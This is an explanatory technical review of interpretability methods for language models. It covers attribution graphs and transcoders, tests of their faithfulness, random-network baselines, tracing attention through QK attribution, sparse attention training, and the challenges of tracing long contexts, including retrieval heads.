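In a hypothetical example, a "can't answer" feature receives +3 from features that mark a conversation and −4 from features for a famous name. The sum, −1, is below the feature's threshold, so its activation is zero. Every edge out of the feature is then zero too, so it has no influence on the output. By default, the graph omits the feature, along with the −4 input that switched it off. The completeness score doesn't reflect this omission because it only covers active nodes.

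Adding all inactive features to the graph isn't practical, because the largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features and only about 235 are active on an average token. Researchers have to know which of the others could have been active if something had been slightly different.

Researchers mainly find the inactive features that matter by contrasting prompts, like the pair about Michael Jordan and Michael Batkin. They run several such pairs and consider only the features that are active on at least one prompt of each pair. But choosing the pairs takes a hypothesis, so the method loses one of its main attractions, the ability to find mechanisms nobody had thought of. Ameisen and colleagues suggest instead removing active features one at a time and recording which inactive ones then become active, but they haven't tested this.

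### Testing predictions against the model

Even a graph with no error nodes could be wrong, because a transcoder could reproduce every activation using different computations from the model's. Ameisen and colleagues ran three kinds of test on the 18-layer model to see how well the graphs predict the effects of intervening on it.

In the simplest test, researchers removed each feature in turn on 20 prompts and measured the change in the model's predictions. A feature's total influence in the graph predicted the size of this change better than its direct edge to the output did, and much better than its activation. This supports using indirect paths in the graphs.

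They then looked at pairs of features. Removing one feature changes the activation of later ones, and the graph gives an estimate of how much. Over the same number of prompts, the estimated and actual effects had a Spearman correlation of 0.72. This measure compares rankings, so 1 would mean that the graph puts all the effects in the right order. At 0.72, a graph is a useful guide to what to test next, but many individual predictions will be off. The comparison also ignored whether an effect was positive or negative.

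The third test compared the local replacement model as a whole with the original. The researchers made the same small change in both and tracked its effects through the later layers. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The errors compounded in later layers, where the direction of the effect got gradually less accurate and its size could be very wrong, especially with larger dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalization is partly responsible, because the original model rescales a change that has grown too large and the local replacement model can't.

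These results seem to conflict with the case studies, where most interventions worked as expected, but the tests in those studies were much coarser. Researchers usually changed a whole group of features at once, checked whether the effects went in the right direction, and picked the range of layers where the effect was largest. A graph makes far more detailed predictions, with a number for each feature's effect on each other feature, and those numbers are unreliable over many layers. All the tests also held attention patterns fixed, so they couldn't detect errors in that part of the explanation.

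### How an accurate transcoder can be wrong

Sparsity is one reason for the mismatch. Training rewards a transcoder for using few active features, and the original model was under no such pressure. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note, gives a small example. The network to be explained computes the absolute value of each of its inputs separately:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

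A transcoder trained on random inputs finds this solution. Olah then made one particular input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$, appear in 5% of the training data. An accurate description of what the network does with $p$ needs three active features, one for each 1. The transcoder instead learned a single feature that detects $p$ as a whole and produces all three outputs, because the sparsity penalty is lower for one active feature than for three.

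The transcoder produces the right outputs but gives a wrong explanation of how the network computes them. In the original network, changing $x_2$ has no effect on $y_1$. In the transcoder, the memorized feature depends on $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ together, so a graph for this input would contain a path from $x_2$ to $y_1$ that the network doesn't have. Adding a penalty for such mismatches in sensitivity removed the memorized feature in this example. Olah asks readers to treat the results as preliminary, and a toy network can't show how common the problem is in language models.

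Training gives cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) an additional push toward shortcuts, because their features can write to many layers at once. *Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* points out that a tool that collapses intermediate steps can't show whether a model works through them or has memorized the answer. There are signs of this in a real model too. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph in *Circuit Tracing* has a seven-step path through features for Copenhagen, along which features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforce each other. The CLT graph replaces the Copenhagen chain with features in layer 1. This makes it much easier to read, but it omits the mutual reinforcement, which is an error if that reinforcement happens in the original model.

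*Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses a test model with known features to check whether accurate reconstruction means recovering the right features. A transcoder reproduced the outputs with a normalized error of 0.01, but the vectors it recovered had an average cosine similarity of only 0.709 with the true vectors that the model writes. An SAE did worse on both measures, with an error of 0.038 and a similarity of 0.465. A low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that a transcoder has found the right features.

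### Small changes that reshuffle the features

A graph lists the features that are active on a prompt, and its predictions rely on roughly the same features staying active after an intervention. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, tested that assumption on TopK SAEs, which give every feature a score, keep the $k$ highest positive scores and set the rest to zero. Suppose an SAE keeps two features, and the top three scores are 5.0, 3.0 and 2.9. If an intervention lowers the second score by only 0.2, to 2.8, the second feature drops from 3.0 to zero and the third rises from zero to 2.9. Li calls a feature's distance from the cutoff its margin.

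The experiment used five public pairs of TopK SAEs on small Pythia models, each pair covering two neighbouring layers. Li intervened on every active feature in the lower layer at 512 positions in a text collection and recorded which features became active in the upper layer. In 74 to 89% of cases, removing a single feature changed the set of active features in the upper layer. When the set changed, the features that entered or left it accounted for an average of 73 to 84% of the total change in activations.

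A standard attribution graph keeps the original selection, so it misses all of this. On one pair of Pythia-70M SAEs, the median error of its predictions was 0.739 of the true change, where predicting no change would give an error of 1. Li's alternative, the margin graph, applies the predicted change to all the scores, including those of inactive features, then selects the top $k$ again. Its median error was 0.121. For interventions that weakened a feature by only 10%, both graphs had small errors, 0.017 and 0.010.

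Li also checked which graph better predicts the model's own output on a task where the model chooses the verb form that agrees with a subject. Li inserted each graph's predicted features into the model and compared the effect with that of the real intervention. This time the standard graph did better, with an average error of 0.146 against the margin graph's 0.285. Predicting no change gave an error of 0.237, which was also better than the margin graph.

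The reason is the reconstruction error. When one feature replaces another, the SAE's description of the activation changes more than the activation itself. On the TopK pairs, the entering and leaving features produced a change 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the change in the activation. The reconstruction error changed at the same time and cancelled the excess, but Li's test held that error constant, as an attribution graph does. Much of the reshuffling therefore comes from the SAE rather than the model. A researcher who sees a feature switch off after an intervention can't assume that the model has stopped using the concept.

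The same cutoff makes graphs depend on chance in training. Li trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting point, and tried to rebuild one SAE's graph from combinations of another's features. This recovered 85% of the graph with all of the second SAE's features, but 47% with just its active ones. Most of the loss came from features just below the cutoff. So two graphs of the same computation can look quite different because slightly different features passed the cutoff.

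It is unclear how far this applies to the published case studies. They used transcoders with JumpReLU, where each feature has its own threshold, and Li didn't test any SAEs of that type. The standard graph's error was only 0.075 on a pair of SAEs with ordinary ReLU, where activations rise smoothly from zero. JumpReLU activations jump when they cross their thresholds, but the number of active features isn't fixed, so JumpReLU features could behave in a way that falls between ReLU features and features in SAEs that fix that number.

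### Explanations of random networks

A more basic objection is that interpretability methods may produce explanations even when there is nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 brain-imaging study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found areas of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many locations without correcting for chance.

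The equivalent in AI is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. The paper collects earlier findings that, on such networks, SAEs still find features that look interpretable and circuit searches still find circuits. Its own experiments use probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect a concept in a model's activations. The researchers trained probes to tell positive from negative film reviews from the activations of BERT, an older Google language model, then repeated this on 100 copies of BERT with random weights.

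They then compared the real result with the random ones. If $T$ is the probe's accuracy and $n$ is the number of random networks, here 100, the p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks with } T_{\text{random}} \ge T_{\text{real}}}{n + 1}.$$

If no random network does as well as the trained one, $\hat{p}$ is 1/101, or about 0.01. On sentiment, no layer of the trained BERT did significantly better than the random networks. Every layer did far better than guessing, which many papers would report as evidence that the model represents sentiment. But guessing is the wrong baseline, because a random network still passes on some information about which words the text contains, and the probe can learn the rest by itself. The trained model's advantage over the random networks did grow in later layers, so the result doesn't rule out that BERT represents sentiment. In a second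 experiment, on parts of speech, only the middle layers did better than the random networks.

Comparison with random networks is a fairly easy fix. According to the paper, a more serious problem is that several incompatible explanations can fit the same evidence equally well. Large networks often have more than one pathway that can produce an answer on its own, and removing one may change little because another takes over. Different circuits can then pass the same test. More data of the same kind won't decide between them, and the paper recommends that researchers report all the explanations that fit, with a measure of uncertainty.

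The paper also responds to other views. One is that these are faults of particular methods, which better methods will fix. The paper replies that many of the fixes so far, such as random baselines and limits on probe complexity, were themselves statistical corrections, so researchers may as well apply such corrections systematically. Another view is that a network really does implement one particular algorithm. That may be true, but the evidence still has to distinguish that algorithm from the alternatives. Preferring the simplest explanation helps, though earlier work on toy models found many incompatible circuits that were both accurate and minimal. A more practical view is that an explanation only needs to be useful. The paper largely agrees, but notes that a test of usefulness also needs a baseline.

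*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses, from its criticism. Ameisen and colleagues describe attribution graphs in a similar way, so the criticism applies less to the graphs than to the conclusions researchers draw from them after intervening. The paper doesn't run its test on attribution graphs. Doing so with fully random networks would require training a new transcoder for each one, which takes a lot of compute. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* uses a control that needs less compute and stays within a single model. It compares intervening on labelled features with intervening on the same number of random features from the same layers.

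The best case studies already pass a stricter test than the BERT probes did. When researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Sacramento", which a random network could not have produced. However, the swap doesn't rule out other explanations, because a graph from a different transcoder, with other features and intermediate steps, might also have predicted "Sacramento".

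## Why is it hard to explain where a model directs its attention?

Attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed, so they leave out the QK circuits, which determine where each attention head attends. A graph can show that a head copied information from one word, but not why the head attended to that word instead of its neighbour.

Ameisen and colleagues focused on case studies in which this gap mattered little. They also found many prompts where the gap made their graphs "essentially useless", and they published two examples.

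### Two graphs that miss the main step

One example is the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". In the graph, features for "Sally" at its first appearance feed directly into the output "Sally". This doesn't explain why the model attended to "Sally" rather than to other words in the prompt, such as "visiting" or "sad".

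The missing step is a match between the two occurrences of "Aunt". Researchers already knew this mechanism, called induction, from much smaller models. An early head copies information from each token to the next, so the position of "Sally" holds the information that the previous token was "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", a later head, the induction head, matches "Aunt" with that information, attends to "Sally" and copies it. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes the match as a pairing between a feature for X at the position that attends (the query side) and a feature for "the previous token was X" at the position it attends to (the key side). The newer graphs are a step backwards on this prompt, because older methods could find this match in two-layer models without MLPs.

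The other failure is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model answers "B", and the graph traces this to a feature for tokens that follow "(B)" and to the letter itself. The graph doesn't explain how the model identified 1945 as the right year. Searching by hand, Ameisen and colleagues found three features that seem to activate on the correct option in multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that they play a crucial role. They guessed that the last position attends to whichever option has these features, but the graph can't test this because its attention is frozen.

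The same gap may affect graphs that look complete. In the graph for the acronym of "The National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" has almost no influence on the answer. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the attention heads attend, which the graph doesn't record.

### A score for every pair of features

A head computes its attention pattern in two steps. If $r_t$ is the residual stream at the query position and $r_s$ the stream at the key position, the head first gives the pair a score $g_{ts}$, and then a function called softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one:

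$$g_{ts} = \frac{(W_Q r_t)^{\top}(W_K r_s)}{\sqrt{d}} = \frac{r_t^{\top}W_{QK}\,r_s}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \alpha_{ts} = \frac{e^{g_{ts}}}{\sum_{u\le t}e^{g_{tu}}}.$$

Here $d$ is the length of the head's query and key vectors, and $W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top}W_K$. The score is bilinear, which means that it is linear in each stream as long as the other stays the same. If a sparse autoencoder describes each stream as a sum of features, with activations $a_i$ and decoder vectors $v_i$, the score splits into one term for each pair of features:

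$$g_{ts} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} a_i(t)\,a_j(s)\;v_i^{\top}W_{QK}\,v_j \;+\; \text{terms for the bias and the error}.$$

Suppose the second "Aunt" has an "Aunt" feature with activation 2, and "Sally" has a "previous token was Aunt" feature with activation 3. If the weight for this pair is 0.5 after dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, the pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the attention score. Halving one activation reduces this to 1.5, and halving both reduces it to 0.75. Removing either feature removes the whole contribution, so there is no meaningful way to split the 3 between them.

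The number of terms also grows quickly. If about a hundred features are active at each position, a later feature receives about a hundred inputs from any one earlier position, but an attention score between two positions has 100 × 100 = 10,000 terms. A prompt of 20 tokens has 210 pairs of positions, counting each position with itself, which makes 2.1 million terms for a single head. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 144 heads, so fully explaining its attention scores on this prompt would take about 300 million terms. Longer texts would have far more.

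Most pairs of features may contribute negligibly to a head's attention score. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) examined the features active at two positions in an example text and found that few pairs interacted much (crosscoders are related to sparse autoencoders). The paper also separates a head's general preferences from its specific matches by splitting each residual stream into an average and a remainder. For example, combining the average query with a specific key shows which tokens the head attends to regardless of the current word.

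### Why one head can mislead

A list of feature pairs explains one head, but models often spread a task over many heads. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) looked for the heads that GPT-2 uses to copy a string of letters. They ranked the heads by importance and needed the top 61 of 144 to account for 90% of the model's preference for the right letter over a wrong one.

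Heads may also make sense only in combination. Suppose two heads both attend to "Sally" and "visiting". The first copies one unit of each word, while the second copies one unit of "Sally" and subtracts one unit of "visiting". Together they move two units of "Sally" and nothing else. Someone studying the first head alone would try to explain why it attends to "visiting", even though the second head cancels the effect.

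This hypothetical arrangement is a form of attention superposition. In *HeadVis*, a paper on a tool for inspecting attention heads, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) say they suspect that it occurs in language models but have no confirmed example.

A single attention head can have several unrelated functions. Earlier work had found that an early head in Claude 3.5 Haiku helps to measure the length of a line by attending from one newline to the previous one. On ordinary text, the same head also connects the pieces of long words and the two tokens that make up a year, such as "1" and "776". The feature pairs for years suggested that it connects the tokens of every year from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers tried each year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986, a limit that explanations of individual examples had not revealed.

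### Putting attention back into the graph

Anthropic published a partial solution in July 2025. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes QK attribution, a method that computes the pairwise terms for a head's score and lists them by size. These lists are useful only if we know which heads matter for the answer, so the researchers also compute "head loadings", which divide each edge of the graph among the heads that carry it.

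Head loadings are hard to compute in the original graphs because one edge can span many layers, with many possible chains of heads along the way. In a model with 12 heads per layer, information can pass each layer through one of the heads or directly through the residual stream, which gives 13 options. Over five layers, that makes $13^5$, or about 370,000 routes, not counting the choice of token positions.

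Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. No edge can then pass through more than one head in a row. For a source feature with activation $a_s$ and vector $v_s$, and a target feature with activation $a_t$ and vector $v_t$, the loading of head $h$ is

$$a_s\,a_t\left(v_t^{\top}W_{OV}^{h}\,v_s\right)\alpha^{h}_{ts}.$$

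Because these graphs don't replace the MLPs with transcoders, edges through an MLP are no longer linear and may describe the model's behaviour only very close to the prompt in question. The researchers also tried two versions that replace or decompose the attention layers' outputs, but errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graphs.

### What the repaired graphs show

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, a small set of heads carries "Sally" to the end of the text. Their attention scores come from two kinds of match, one that favours any name and one that favours the names of aunts and uncles. To test this, Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the key side of the important heads, without changing the rest of the model's input. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts.

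The researchers also traced how information about the word "Aunt" reaches the position of "Sally". Heads at "Sally" attend back to "Aunt" because a "first name" feature pairs with a feature for titles that precede names, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.". Both steps therefore rely on broad categories, rather than the exact repetition described in the textbook account of induction. When the name was "Aunt Mary Sue" and the prompt ended at the second "Mary", the heads also used an exact match between "Mary" and "token after Mary". This match and the one for aunts and uncles added to the attention score independently.

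The intervention on "Sally" required changing roughly 3 to 10% of the model's heads. Kamath and colleagues suspect that when some heads stop attending to the name, later heads compensate by starting to attend to it. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many. Switching off one head and seeing no effect is therefore poor evidence that the head does nothing.

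For the World War II question, the repaired graph supports much of the earlier guess. The important heads tend to attend to tokens with "correct answer" features in any context, and more strongly when other features indicate that a multiple-choice answer is due. The researchers weakened the "correct answer" features on option B and strengthened them on A or C, and report that this confirmed the mechanism. This explains how the model finds the option marked as correct, but how it identifies 1945 as the right answer is still largely unexplained. The marking seems to combine features for 1945 with features for the end of the war, but error nodes hide how that information gets from the question to the option.

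The method also revealed a mechanism that the older graphs would have hidden. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. The graphs for the two questions contain fairly similar features on the word "banana", and nothing in them explains why the answers are opposite. The difference is in which heads carry these features. One set of heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another set does so when it doesn't. Changing "yellow" features to "red" ones in the input to these heads' QK circuits turned the "Yes" into a "No".

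The same heads seem to check simple sums. For "18+5=23", they pair a feature for numbers at intervals of five with the feature for "5". Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model first works out the right answer and then compares it with the one in the question. They call this conclusion preliminary and don't know how many kinds of statements these heads can check.

### What QK attribution leaves out

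QK attribution explains the score a head gives a position, but what the head copies depends on the position's weight, which also depends on the scores of all the other positions. Suppose a head gives 1945 a score of 3 and the other two years a score of 1 each. Softmax then gives 1945 a weight of 79%. If the score for 1865 rises to 3, the weight on 1945 falls to 47%, even though the feature pairs behind its own score haven't changed. Researchers can get the relevant numbers for every position, but they still have to search by hand for the ones that matter. In their later study of single heads, Luger and colleagues also examined one pair of positions at a time, so they couldn't see any mechanism that depends on how scores compare across positions.

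Word order is also hard to account for. Many models use rotary embeddings, which change the attention score according to how far apart two tokens are, so part of the score comes from information that isn't in the residual stream. For example, if a text mentions several aunts, the model should usually pick the most recent one. Kamath and colleagues left the question of how it does this to future work.

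Even a well-supported label for a head can be too narrow. Luger and colleagues re-examined a head that selects the answer in multiple-choice questions by looking at the ordinary text on which it was most active. None of the top examples was a multiple-choice question. More generally, the head seems to find earlier content that the model is about to repeat, for instance in a dialogue between two speakers. The researchers' best guess is that this is a single function, but they can't yet describe it precisely enough to test.

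The words at two positions may also not show why a head attends from one to the other. In one text about a trip to Zambia, a head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that "a", and the later head responded to the mismatch between the two countries. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

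### Training a model to attend to less

One way to get simpler explanations is to change the model. Draye and colleagues gave every pair of positions in every head a gate that is either open or closed, and trained existing models to keep as few gates open as possible:

$$\min_{\theta}\sum_{\ell}\mathbb{E}\left[|A_{\ell}|\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{CE}\le\tau.$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $|A_{\ell}|$ is the number of open gates in layer $\ell$, CE is the model's prediction error, and $\tau$ is a limit slightly above the original model's error. GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, had an original error of 3.48 and a limit of 3.50. After training, only 0.22% of its possible connections were still open. OLMo-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, had an original error of 2.25 and a limit of 2.29, and it kept 0.44% of its possible connections.

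The sparse GPT-2 needed 9 heads for the copying task, down from 61. To see whether the graphs also became simpler, the researchers trained cross-layer transcoders on both versions of GPT-2 and compared ten pruned graphs. In the sparse model, accounting for 90% of an average edge took 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads. Working out which heads carried a graph's edges took several minutes instead of several hours.

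On the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads accounted for 80% of the connection from "large" to "small", compared with more than forty in the original GPT-2. Features for both "opposite" and "large" led those heads to attend to "large". Kamath and colleagues had found a similar mechanism for the French version of this task in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Suppressing the "opposite" features in that model made it produce synonyms of "small".

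However, these graphs describe the retrained model, which may compute its answers differently from the original GPT-2 even though its prediction error is nearly the same. The change from 61 heads to 9 suggests that retraining reorganized at least some of the computation. The test on graphs also covers only GPT-2, trained on sequences of 64 tokens, because training a cross-layer transcoder for OLMo-7B would have taken too much compute.

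### Finding better units for attention

Other researchers leave the model as it is and look for units that are easier to interpret than heads. In 2024, the LessWrong post *Decomposing the QK Circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* proposed transcoders for queries and keys. The method trains two sparse dictionaries side by side, one for each, then searches for a small set of feature pairs that can reproduce the attention pattern.

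Attention is hard to explain because most of the variation in queries and keys has almost no effect on it. If the highest-scoring position has a score of 3, softmax gives another position a weight near zero whether it scores −5 or −10. A dictionary trained to reproduce the full vectors would use much of its capacity on such differences, so the proposal is to train it on the attention pattern instead.

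More recent tools replace the whole attention layer. The research group OpenMOSS combines transcoders for the MLPs with Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa), which divides attention into many units that each write in a single direction. In April 2026, Lin, Chanin and Hanna announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that Neuronpedia could draw graphs using this combination for Qwen3-1.7B. Each attention unit appears as a node, with a list of the feature pairs that led it to attend where it did.

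A Lorsa unit has a simple output but a complex way of selecting positions. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) reports that performance dropped significantly when the units' query and key vectors were smaller than those of the original heads, so the units kept the full size. This suggests that choosing where to attend often involves many independent matches at once. If so, even a perfectly isolated unit could be hard to describe in words.

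Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, start from a concept and look for the part of a head that matches it. For each query $q$, they take a key $k^{+}$ that shares a chosen property with the query and a key $k^{-}$ that doesn't, and keep everything else equal. They then compare the averages:

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\left[q\,(k^{+})^{\top}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[q\,(k^{-})^{\top}\right].$$

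The remainder of $\Delta C$ comes from the match on that property, and a standard matrix decomposition gives the directions the head uses for it. In small trained heads with two known properties, the method recovered the right number of directions as long as the head had enough dimensions for both. Swapping the two properties' values between two keys moved all the attention from one position to the other. When the head had too few dimensions, the properties overlapped and the method did not separate them cleanly.

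Lee and colleagues also applied the method to Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B, where they studied heads that pick out list items in a given category, such as fruit. The method works on larger models than most alternatives do, but a researcher has to choose the property in advance, so it can't discover a match that nobody has thought of.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) deal more directly with how attention computations are spread over heads. They divide the model's weight matrices into simple parts, trained so that only a few are necessary on any given input. The parts don't have to follow the boundaries between heads, and in the attention layers they typically span several. In one example, a query part that activates on some forms of "to be" interacts with a key part to detect "it" followed by such a verb. The model had four layers and 67 million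 parameters, about half as many as the smallest GPT-2.

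## Can the tools follow a very long document?

Most attribution graphs cover prompts far shorter than what current models can read. The case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped at about a hundred tokens, and later work with the same kind of graph hasn't gone much further. *CodeCircuit* (2026), which uses attribution graphs of Gemma-2-2B to judge whether generated code is correct, skips prompts longer than 550 characters and keeps at most 8,192 features per graph. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) gives the input limit for Google's Gemini as 1,040,000 tokens, about ten thousand times the length of the longest Haiku prompts.

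This gap is partly an engineering problem, because tracing a long text takes too much memory and time. It is also a conceptual problem, because an answer may draw on hundreds of passages at once, and a complete record of their effects could be too complicated for anyone to understand.

### How the work grows with length

If about a hundred features are active at each position, a text of $n$ tokens has about $100n$ active features. The number of attention pairs grows faster, because each position can attend to itself and every earlier position, giving $n(n+1)/2$ pairs per head.

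| Tokens | Active features | Attention pairs per head |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 5,050 |
| 10,000 | 1 million | 50 million |
| 100,000 | 10 million | 5 billion |
| 1,040,000 | 104 million | 541 billion |

A text a thousand times longer has a thousand times as many features but about a million times as many attention pairs. Explaining each attention score in terms of pairs of features would multiply the numbers in the last column by roughly another 10,000.

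*Stream* (Rosser, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much memory is needed to store attention patterns for long texts. At 100,000 tokens, one head's pattern takes 20 gigabytes. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, has 34 layers with 8 heads each, so all its patterns would take about 5.4 terabytes (the paper gives 3.84). Running the model takes less memory, because standard software computes attention in small blocks and discards each block after use. A model can therefore read a text whose attention patterns are too large for a researcher to save.

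The time people need to do the analysis is another limit. In 2025, Anthropic said that understanding a circuit took a few hours of work, even for prompts with only tens of words.

Better software and more memory would help with all of this except the last part, but they wouldn't solve the conceptual problem, which is that pruning only makes a graph readable when a few sources account for most of the influence. Suppose a model reads a long novel and is asked when a ship left port. If one sentence gives the date, a graph could trace the answer to that sentence and drop nearly everything else. But if the question is whether the captain grew more cautious during the voyage, the answer might depend on a thousand sentences that each contribute 0.1%. A graph that keeps 80% of the influence would then have to keep 800 of them.

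### Searching for the important links

Rosser and colleagues tackle the memory problem with an algorithm called Stream, which finds a head's strongest attention links without computing the whole pattern. It cuts the text into blocks, for instance of 32 tokens, or about a sentence. For each block, it then looks for the $k$ earlier blocks that matter most:

1. It divides the earlier text into $k$ long stretches and splits each stretch in half.
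2. It scores each half using one sample block from it, and keeps the $k$ halves with the highest scores.
3. It splits those again and repeats until each remaining piece is a single block.

Each round halves the pieces, so total work grows roughly as $n\log n$ instead of $n^2$, and memory grows in proportion to $n$. The researchers run the model with only the selected links and look for the smallest $k$ at which it still produces the same next two tokens.

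Researchers tested Stream on Gemma 3 1B with a "needle in a haystack" task, in which the model has to find one relevant sentence (the needle) in a long, irrelevant text. With texts of up to 20,000 tokens, they could discard 90 to 96% of the links and still see a path from the needle to the answer. On written reasoning of up to 10,000 tokens, they could discard 97 to 99%.

Removing 96% of the links still leaves nearly 8,000 for each head in a 20,000-token text, which has 625 blocks and about 196,000 pairs of blocks. To narrow these down, Rosser and colleagues compared two settings on a 1,000-token text. The model found the needle with $k = 6$ but not with $k = 3$. The links present only in the successful run suggested two routes from the needle to the output, one through a pair of blocks in the middle of the text and one through the last few blocks.

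The routes Stream finds are candidates for where the information travelled. Stream does not analyze the MLPs, and the researchers make no causal claims about the links. It can show that a late passage attended to an early one, but not what the model computed from the two. The researchers designed Stream for texts of 100,000 tokens or more but tested it only up to 20,000.

Another option is to train the model to use fewer links. Draye and colleagues tried their sparse training on a version of Llama 3.2 1B that reads up to 8,192 tokens. With about 0.4% of its attention links active, it found the needle in 91.9% of cases, compared with 91.8% for an ordinary version. This shows that a model can retrieve facts through very few links at that length, but the researchers didn't trace how the model reached its answers. They call interpretability at 64,000 to 128,000 tokens an open challenge.

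### Attention heads that retrieve facts

A researcher who only wants to know how a model finds a fact in a long text can look for the heads that fetch it. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, did this with about 600 needle tests per model, on texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens. They count a head as copying a token if its strongest attention falls on a token in the needle, and the model is writing that same token. The head's retrieval score is the share of the needle that it copies:

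$$\text{retrieval score} = \frac{\text{needle tokens the head copies}}{\text{tokens in the needle}}.$$

A head that copies 9 tokens of a 10-token needle scores 0.9. In every model tested, only about 3 to 6% of the heads had an average score above 0.1.

The researchers then switched off the 50 highest-scoring heads, around 5% of all heads. All the models' scores on the needle test fell below 50 out of 100, while switching off random heads did much less damage. In one test, the needle said that the best thing to do in San Francisco was to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park. Without its retrieval heads, the model fluently recommended going to the beach. Switching off these heads also lowered scores on questions about recent news articles by up to 23.1%, so they matter outside artificial tests.

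Retrieval heads resemble the induction heads that help a model repeat "Sally" after "Aunt". *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) distinguishes induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern, from retrieval heads, which copy a distant passage to answer a question.

But a copying test for retrieval can miss heads that help a model paraphrase a passage or reason about it, as *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out. For example, a text might connect someone called Yuki with the Eiffel Tower, and a question might require the answer "Yuki" without mentioning the tower. A head could attend to "Eiffel Tower" and add information that favours "Yuki", but the test would not count this as retrieval because the attended and generated tokens differ.

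Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, instead measure how much a head's output favours the right answer. For a source position $j$ and an answer token $y$, the contribution is

$$\phi_j = u_y^{\top}\left(\alpha_j W_O v_j\right),$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the attention weight on that position, $W_O v_j$ is the information the head copies from there, and $u_y$ is the direction that raises the logit of $y$. The head's score is the total contribution from the needle, minus the average contribution from a stretch of the same length elsewhere in the text.

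On questions that the model can't answer by copying, switching off the top 50 heads in Qwen3-8B cut its score from 0.401 to zero. Switching off the 50 heads with the highest copying scores cut it only to 0.292. The model could still do arithmetic and recall facts from training, so the top 50 heads seem fairly specific to retrieval.

The same 50 heads also matter when an answer combines several facts. Switching them off reduced accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require facts from different paragraphs. In the Gemma 3 and OLMo models, however, removing the heads found by the copying test reduced accuracy more. The experiment shows that the model needs these heads to answer, but not where it combines the facts or what it does with them.

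The scoring method also gives low scores to heads that draw on a whole document. Suppose every token of a 1,000-token text contributes 0.1 to a head. A 10-token needle contributes 1, but so does any other stretch of 10 tokens, so the head's score is zero. Gema and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss this kind of diffuse integration. They also identified the heads using texts of only 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

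### One set of features for a whole turn

Researchers can also reduce the amount of material by describing larger pieces of text. Anthropic notes that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax or particular words. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, average the residual stream over each turn of a conversation, meaning one message from the user or the assistant:

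$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}x_t.$$

Here $T$ is the set of tokens in the turn. Averaging tends to cancel out details that vary from token to token, while topic and tone persist. An otherwise ordinary sparse autoencoder is then trained on these averages. With 128 features for each turn at each of four layers, a conversation of 10 turns and 250 tokens gives about 5,000 nodes, compared with 128,000 for ordinary per-token features.

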